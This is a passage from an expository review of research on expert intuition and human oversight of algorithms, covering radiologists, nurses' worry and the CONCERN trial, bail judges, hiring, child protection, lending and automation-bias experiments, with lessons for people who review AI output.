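For scans without any visible sign, then, the radiologists' impression would catch about one more case in 20 than guessing would. Brennan and colleagues call the signal quite small. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, and only about half would have done so by guessing. It also didn't depend on a few odd images. When Brennan and colleagues averaged the ratings of the two best readers, they had to remove 23 of the 40 images before the result fell below chance.

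But "20 of 23" describes the readers as a group. With only 40 images on each side, a reader who guesses will often score 0.56 or 0.44, and a single reader needs about 0.63 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Only two readers scored above that. An organisation that wanted to use such impressions would need to test each person on many more cases to find out whose to trust.

Brennan and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from ordinary practice. In earlier research, radiologists called some women back because something felt wrong, although they could not locate it. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not called back.

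### Longer looks, second looks and other readers

Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, tested whether half a second is too short for the impression to develop and whether a longer look weakens it. Sixteen radiologists saw each image for half a second. Another 11 could look for as long as they liked but were told to report their gut feeling and not to search. On scans taken before any cancer was visible, the second group had a higher d-prime but no clear advantage in AUC, and Raat and colleagues concluded that extra time brought no consistent gain. Untrained students performed at chance under both conditions.

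The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two groups took part a year apart, and the pre-cancer scans happened to show less dense tissue than the normal ones, which may have hidden part of the signal. The second group also spent only about 5.5 seconds on each scan, while a routine screening examination, which has several images, takes about two minutes. The study therefore shows that a gut feeling doesn't improve much over a few seconds, but it didn't test careful reading, which is clearly better than a glimpse for visible cancers.

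Radiologists' first impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 radiologists rated the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.75 counts as good, and researchers usually want at least 0.6. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6 when their two sets of ratings were compared, and none reached 0.75. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that a radiologist who feels nothing wrong should keep searching. An overseer of AI work who treats an expert's lack of unease as approval would make the mistake they warn against.

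A noisy signal can still be useful if it catches what other checks miss, and some evidence suggests that a radiologist's first impression does. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had 19 radiologists rate 60 cases twice, once from a glimpse and once under normal conditions. Among the cancers, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a cancer that looked mild on careful reading was no less likely to have looked bad at a glance. Multiplying the two ratings raised the radiologists' AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of them.

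The researchers then combined the glimpse ratings with the score of a deep-learning tool that the radiologists never saw. The tool alone had an AUC of 0.79, and adding the average rating of 53 radiologists raised it to 0.88. We would hope for this result if people's unspoken impressions can help check a machine, but the test had only 20 cancers, and the margins of error overlap widely. Averaging 53 ratings also removes most of the noise that makes one person's glimpse unreliable, and no hospital could have 53 radiologists rate every case. With a single radiologist's ratings, the gain averaged about 3%, and 19 of the 53 radiologists' ratings brought no improvement.

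Radiologists may be unable to say what they are responding to, but other people may be able to identify it. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) report that features a computer extracts from the whole image can predict radiologists' first impressions. Novices can also begin to learn the skill without an explanation. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 untrained people nine training sessions in which the only feedback was the correct category of each image, and 12 of them improved. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how people acquire intuition.

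### Worry as a reason to call for help

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, specialists who come to an ordinary ward when a patient is getting worse. Staff usually call the team when a vital sign, such as breathing rate or blood pressure, crosses a fixed limit. Nurses often became uneasy before that point, but could find it hard to get help without a number to report. Some hospitals therefore let staff call the team because of "worry or concern" alone.

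Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, describe how much the rules for calling the team differ. Some let a nurse call on worry alone. Others add worry to a combined score, so the vital signs must have worsened too, and some leave it out. In the studies they reviewed, six of the seven Australian teams listed worry as a reason to call, and none of the three British teams did.

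Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, chosen from 4,006 records, to find out what makes nurses worry about a patient. They collected 170 descriptions of such worries and reduced them to 37 signs, then to 10 indicators. Most of the indicators are things a nurse can name, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, new confusion, restlessness, or a patient who isn't recovering as expected. The tenth, "knowing without a rationale", covers gut feelings and a sense that something is wrong.

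That last indicator appears in 11 of the 18 studies, but in none of the five that analysed actual worry calls to a team. Nurses made those calls for reasons such as pain, confusion or difficulty breathing. They may rarely call because of a feeling alone, or they may find a more acceptable reason before they call. In either case, much of what hospitals record as worry is knowledge that nurses can state when asked, like most of the physicists' reasons for dismissing the fringe paper. The worry still comes early, because a patient can look grey and restless while every vital sign is within its limits.

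Douw and colleagues could not establish whether letting nurses call for help because they are worried improves patients' outcomes. Their review also can't show what share of deteriorating patients nurses notice, because the studies started from cases in which a nurse had recognised trouble or called for help, and so left out patients who got worse without worrying anyone.

The largest recent set of figures has the same gap. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,634 rapid response calls at a private hospital in São Paulo over two years in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*. Nurses made 27% of the calls on worry alone and another 39% on worry together with abnormal vital signs. After worry-only calls, 40% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% after calls based on vital signs alone.

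The title presents the lower figure as a benefit, on the theory that early calls spare patients a transfer. The figure is equally consistent with nurses calling about patients who were less ill. Doctors also decide whom to transfer partly by vital signs, so patients with normal readings would tend to stay on the ward anyway. Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

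The 40% is more informative as a measure of how often the worry was justified. There were 1,263 worry-only calls over about 72,000 admissions, fewer than one for every 50. If two in five of those calls led to intensive care, nurses were not calling at random. The team also gave drugs after 77% of the worry-only calls, about as often as after calls for abnormal vital signs. But nobody counted the patients who got worse without a call, or the worries that nurses did not report.

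Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of ‘My Gut Feeling’*, asked emergency doctors to judge, after a brief look at a patient, whether the patient was seriously ill by published criteria. The doctors correctly identified 73.9% of the seriously ill patients and wrongly flagged 16.7% of the others. Those rates give a d-prime of about 1.6, well above the d-prime for a glimpse at a mammogram. But the doctors also knew each patient's main complaint and vital signs, so the results don't show how much of their accuracy came from looking at the patient.

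### Turning intuition into a score

Several groups have tried to make nurses' unease easier to record and compare. Haegdorens and colleagues developed the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale, on which a nurse rates nine signs, including facial expression, gaze, skin colour and unusual behaviour, as 0 (not present), 1 (present) or 2 (very present). A total of 5 or more out of 18 marks the patient as high risk, even if every vital sign is normal. Its developers found that it did better than the National Early Warning Score, a British scale based on vital signs.

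In their commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) object that the difference between "present" and "very present" on the scale is undefined, so two nurses could score the same patient differently. Changes in skin colour are also harder to see on dark skin. The data came from one hospital, and the developers compared the scale with only one alternative. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the scale alongside vital signs.

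Their first objection points to a problem with any such scale. Objective definitions would make the ratings more consistent, but they would also limit nurses to what the definitions cover. Something similar happened when Douw and colleagues later turned the ten indicators they had found into a score, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. They included nine of the indicators and left out knowing without a rationale.

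Another tool, the Worry Factor, avoids the problem by not requiring nurses to identify any signs. Nurses rate their concern on a five-level scale, where anything above 1 means they think the patient may be deteriorating. These ratings predicted transfers to intensive care, resuscitation calls and calls to the rapid response team. The link to rapid response calls is weak evidence, since a worried nurse is the person most likely to make the call. An overseer of AI work could do the equivalent by recording how uneasy a reviewer feels about each output before anyone asks for reasons.

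### CONCERN: reading worry from the chart

A system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) relies on what nurses do when they are worried, rather than on questions put to them. Worried nurses check on the patient more often than the rules require and write optional comments. Colleagues seldom read these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that a nurse with paper charts could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, and that electronic records offer no obvious substitute.

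CONCERN's developers trained a machine-learning model on 217,166 hospital stays. It uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. It considers how often and when nurses record observations, along with their notes and decisions about giving medication. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the main screen used by all the patient's nurses and doctors, who can open it to see what is driving the score. The developers report that it warns of deterioration 42 hours earlier than other leading systems.

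Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested CONCERN in four hospitals in two American health systems. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays.

| Outcome | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
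| Deaths in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | risk down 35.6% |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | risk up 24.9% |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | risk down 7.5% |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 11.2% shorter |

The changes in risk are adjusted for age, other illnesses and time spent in intensive care. In its summary, the medical publisher NEJM estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions showed no clear difference. Staff may have moved patients to intensive care while there was still time to help them, which would help explain why transfers rose and deaths fell.

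The published 11.2% reduction in length of stay does not match the averages in the table or the adjusted ratio of 0.914, which both imply about 8.6%. NIH's grant summary, *Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (CONCERN)* (2024), gives a 27% reduction in the likelihood of death, while the trial gives 35.6%. The summary calls the 27% an interim result of the trial. Its record is from 2024, but it describes a renewal grant that began in April 2023, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. The 27% is therefore an earlier estimate from the same trial.

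A more serious complication is that Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the first bad event of the stay, so they recorded a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died there as a transfer. Going by the adjusted risks, the units with the icon had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than they would have had without it. Part of the benefit could therefore be an artefact of the counting. It is implausible that all of it is, because nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die.

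A follow-up analysis listed by Columbia University found that, among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from units with the icon died less often. This is reassuring, though sending milder cases to intensive care would by itself lower the death rate there. The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded some patients on those units who later died.

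### Whose judgement saved the patients

Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Its inputs do depend on them, but the trial can't show what produced the benefit. Nurses on the usual-care units also noticed things and charted them, but no model summarised their charting and no icon showed the summary to their colleagues. The benefit could have come from the nurses' perception, the model's weighting of it, the display, or just an hourly prompt to think about who might be getting worse. To separate these, the trial would have needed some units with the same icon but a score based only on vital signs.

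Frequent charting is also an imperfect sign of a nurse's intuition, because a doctor may have ordered hourly checks or the nurse may have a clear reason for making them. The events the model was trained to predict included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care. Staff initiate both, so the model was partly predicting what worried staff would do next.

A later study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring what the nurses' signal adds. Using the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 American hospitals, the researchers tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead from a standard vital-signs score, how often staff recorded observations, or both.

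| Basis of the prediction | Bad outcomes caught | Alarms that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Frequency of recording | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

How often staff looked at a patient was about as informative as what they measured, and the two together did better than either alone. On the F-measure, which combines the first two columns, vital signs scored 0.16, recording frequency 0.19 and the combination 0.25. The nurses' signal seems to carry information that the vital signs lack, although an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.8.

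Some of this gain over vital signs alone may come from model fitting rather than from the nurses. The vital-signs score used fixed points and a fixed cut-off, while the weights in the combined model were fitted to the data. Wan and colleagues did not test a fitted model that used only vital signs. They also used a simpler model than the one in the trial, without the time of day or day of the week. All their patients were in intensive care, where staff watch everyone closely. On an ordinary ward, where a nurse has more choice about whom to check, an extra visit might reveal more about what the nurse has sensed.

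## Field records of people overruling algorithms

Bail judges, hiring managers, child-protection workers and loan officers often see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, unlike most of the medical staff in these studies. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Courts and companies record these decisions, and often what happened afterwards, so researchers can check whether overruling the algorithm helped.

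### Meehl and the broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians, who combined the facts of a case in their heads, with formulas that combined them by fixed rules. The formulas usually predicted at least as well. Only about 20 such comparisons existed then. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician.

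Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore a formula. Suppose the formula predicts very well whether a certain man will go to the cinema each week. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home, whatever the formula predicts. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data used to build it.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula, but it isn't tacit knowledge, because anyone who knows about the leg can say so and others can check. A feeling that the man is not in the mood for the cinema is a much weaker reason, but it would lead to the same override.

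### Bail judges against an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended jail for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended jail.

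A judge can reduce misconduct without any skill by jailing more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 out of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated least risky.

But the judge will have jailed some of those 80, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Leaving them out could bias the result, because the judge may have had good reasons to jail them. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

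The courts' shift system let the researchers get around this problem. Defendants arrested at about the same time and place went to whichever judge was on duty, so the assignment was close to random and the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases show roughly how often all defendants would misbehave if released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at each release rate.

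About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. The 90% figure applies to the judges as a group, because the data on most individual judges are too noisy to show reliably whether they did better or worse. It also covers all of a judge's overrides together, so a judge who did worse overall may still have been right in many cases. Giving more weight to serious crimes barely changed the result, and a more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed 95% of the judges.

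Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released. Among the defendants the judges actually released, 15.9% misbehaved. The difference of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

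### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Years of experience did not predict who would do well, nor did a law degree or how often a judge overruled the algorithm. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background had a clear link to performance.

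To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group included every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it extended beyond the best 10% of judges. Its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

Both groups weighed the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians mostly had. The stronger judges did better than theirs, so they seem to have been responding to something useful that the model missed.

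Angelova and colleagues call this private information, meaning anything a judge knows that the algorithm doesn't use, which can include things the judge could put into words. Judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included things such as homelessness, the details of the charge and any concerns a court officer had noted. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to the officer's warnings, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported paying more attention to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. A better algorithm could use much of this information.

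Yet the facts the researchers coded from the reports explained almost none of the stronger group's 1.5-point advantage. The rest may come from a feel for how the facts of a case fit together, which would be tacit knowledge, or from details that nobody coded. Stronger judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol treatment more often, which may have prevented misconduct they had not foreseen. Some of the advantage is probably luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results, so the stronger group would include some who were lucky.

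The weaker judges also seemed to overreact to shocking cases. Judges sometimes handled a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while out on bail. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case gave little information about the next defendant. After such a case, judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the stronger ones, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm rated low-risk. A reviewer who has just seen an AI system fail badly could similarly become too wary of its next output.

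### Hiring managers and child-protection workers

Managers who overruled a hiring test also tended to choose badly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but 445 managers could still hire whom they liked. The firms' main problem was turnover, with the median worker leaving after 99 days. Workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test. But managers who made more exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay.

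Some of these exceptions may not have been the manager's choice, because the data do not include job offers and a green applicant might have turned one down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Where firms measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people either.

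These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, these were poor conditions for developing intuition. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault gave the algorithm incorrect inputs, such as zeros in place of information about the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with recalculated scores.

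When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The county provided services to the family in more than half of the underrated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

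The workers did take the tool into account. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But they may not have sensed that particular scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the correct information in the family's records. Someone who forms their own view from this evidence and gives the score only some weight will correct many errors without noticing them.

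The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They sometimes used details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation turned up those details, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did. They also note that the workers learned the job before the score existed, and question whether people trained with it would do as well.

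### When disagreement helped lenders

Lending experiments have had mixed results on whether an algorithm does better alone or with a person working with it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, so its advantage came from more complex or riskier ones.

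In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had loan officers and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together, varying how much information the officers had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of either the officers or the algorithm alone. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview with Tian Lu, attributes this to encouraging officers to question the algorithm. But by Lu's description, the researchers varied whether officers saw the algorithm's reasons, so the experiment does not show that simply telling people to be sceptical works.

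Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a few corrections. Officers were most likely to be right when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons did not make officers disagree much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu credits the improvement to "identifiable signals rather than intuition", so the officers succeeded for reasons they could state.

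Wang and colleagues also found that differences in how officers and the algorithm made decisions led them to disagree more but did not improve the joint result. An officer who merely thinks differently from the algorithm may not catch any of its mistakes.

People can improve on an algorithm's recommendations when they have information it lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender and found that loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used soft information, which is hard to reduce to numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Some soft information may be tacit, such as an impression of whether an owner is reliable, but officers can often put soft information into a sentence even when the application form has no box for it. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang) reported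 a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made better decisions when they had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations.

### What an override can and cannot reveal

These records have an advantage over laboratory tests because the decisions affected real people and researchers could see many of the results. But an override looks the same in the records whether the person knew a decisive fact, used a skill they could not describe, or acted on prejudice. Good results suggest that the person knew something useful, but not whether they could have put it into words. The bail study went furthest in separating these explanations. It checked how much of the better judges' advantage the written reports could account for, and most of it remained unexplained.

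People may also follow or overrule an algorithm because of the consequences for themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed what judges risk by their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice might expect less blame if the person commits a crime. A judge's agreement with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the judge thought it was right.

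In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that judges follow a tool more when they see it in more of their cases, and less when it labels many people high-risk or makes mistakes they know about. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested with 181 recruiters whether a more accurate tool could make people less careful. How well people overrule one version of an algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how they would handle the next.

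### From risk scores to text, code and research

The algorithms in these studies predicted what people would do, and Shanteau found that experts tend to judge human behaviour badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such forecasts from diagnosis, where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. A bug in a program or a false citation, for example, can be found before anyone uses the work. The 90% figure for bail judges is therefore a poor guide to how often engineers are wrong when they reject AI-written code. Research involves both kinds of judgment. Checking a proof for gaps is diagnosis, but predicting whether a new line of research will succeed is forecasting, so a reviewer's hunch about it deserves much of the suspicion that the bail judges' overrides do.

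The differences between individual judges are more likely to carry over to the review of AI outputs. An organisation that lets reviewers reject AI work without giving reasons should look at each reviewer's results, because the better judges were neither more experienced nor readier to disagree. The Allegheny workers had access to the calls and records, and access to source material matters for generated text too. Someone who checks an AI-written summary without opening the original documents has no independent view to compare it with, although opening them takes some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

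Contradictory reasons may be a less useful warning for people reviewing a language model's answers than they were for the loan officers, because a model can write a consistent explanation for a wrong answer. A contradiction is still a good reason to recheck the answer, but a reviewer who finds none learns much less about whether the answer is right.

Meehl's formula could not take account of the broken leg, so a person had to overrule it. With a language model, a reviewer can mention the leg and ask for a new answer. If reviewers do this whenever they can, a larger share of their remaining overrides will rest on unspoken skill or bias rather than on facts they could have stated.

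A reviewer's contribution is harder to measure for AI-generated work than for bail decisions. The bail algorithm ranked every defendant, so researchers could work out whom it would have released at any release rate. AI-written reports usually have no such ranking, and reviewers often edit them instead of accepting or rejecting them. To measure what the reviewer contributed, an organisation would at least have to keep the unedited version and have someone assess both versions.

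Nobody sees how rejected code would have performed, just as nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released. Following the bail study, a company could assign outputs to reviewers at random and use the more lenient reviewers' cases to estimate what the stricter ones wrongly reject. Unlike a court, which cannot release defendants as an experiment, the company could also run a sample of the rejected code in a test environment.

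## Experiments in which experts check AI output

Experimenters can give reviewers AI output that contains faults the experimenters already know about, count how many the reviewers catch, and see whether experienced people catch more. Real decisions are often harder to check. For example, nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The main danger in these experiments is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Few of the experiments isolate unspoken judgement, because most participants also had time to reason in words.

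### Whether experience protects a reviewer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

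| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the success rate when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced group, though, got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital whose AI system rarely failed might therefore see little difference between its senior and junior readers until the system made a mistake.

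The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading, so nobody can say how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

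In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the tool had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm.

The three least experienced radiologists were certain that these spots were healthy in 19 of 30 ratings when they worked alone, but in only 7 when they used the tool. For three board-certified radiologists the number fell from 18 to 14, and for three certified neuroradiologists it stayed at 19. With only three people in each group, one unusually independent expert could account for much of the difference between groups. The tool also helped the least experienced radiologists find more of the real aneurysms,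 raising their share from 69% to 100%.

The experts may have resisted better here because the tool's claims were easier to check. A neuroradiologist can look closely at the marked stretch of artery, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole examination. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its answer is harder to verify. But two radiologists in Kim's experiment gave another reason for going along with the tool, saying they would feel compelled to follow up its findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them. A reviewer's sense that the AI's answer is wrong can't serve as a check if the reviewer is afraid to act on it.

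Unlike a false alarm, a cancer that an AI tool misses gives the reader no prompt to look. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked less at the cases with missed cancers. Radiologists can sense an abnormality from a half-second glimpse, but that ability may help little if the AI draws their eyes elsewhere. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in detection might be smaller in ordinary screening.

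None of these experiments isolated unspoken judgement. The readers gave ratings rather than reasons, but they could search the images and reason about what they saw. The results therefore show how well their judgement as a whole withstood bad advice.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which suggests that book knowledge alone does not fully protect people from being misled. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

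Asking reviewers for their own view before they see the AI's can make the AI less helpful to them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which early computer suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses while late ones made little difference. Doctors who have already made up their minds are harder to mislead but also harder to help. For oversight, being hard to mislead probably matters more, because the aim is to catch the AI's mistakes.

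### Wrong advice from language models

When a language model gives reasons for its answer, a reviewer has more to check, but the reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions.

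Doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

That gap overstates the harm, because the comparison group had the benefit of correct advice. Sánchez also points out that every doctor had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Graders scored the evidence the doctors gave for and against each diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. The trial therefore mainly tested stated reasoning, and a doctor's unease about a suggestion would have raised their score only if it led to a better answer.

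*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how well doctors tell good advice from bad. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. Their reaction to advice that contradicted them depended heavily on whether it came with a citation that supported it:

| Advice that contradicted the physician | Physician gave up a wrong answer for the model's right one | Physician gave up a right answer when the model was wrong | Approximate d-prime |
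|---|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 1.0 |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 0.35 |

In the last column, the first percentage is used as the detection rate and the second as the false-alarm rate, with good advice as the thing to be detected. When an answer had a supporting citation, physicians accepted far more of both the good and the bad advice and were worse at telling them apart. The citation may not have caused all of this, because the physicians themselves judged whether it supported the answer, and someone already persuaded by an answer may read its citation generously.

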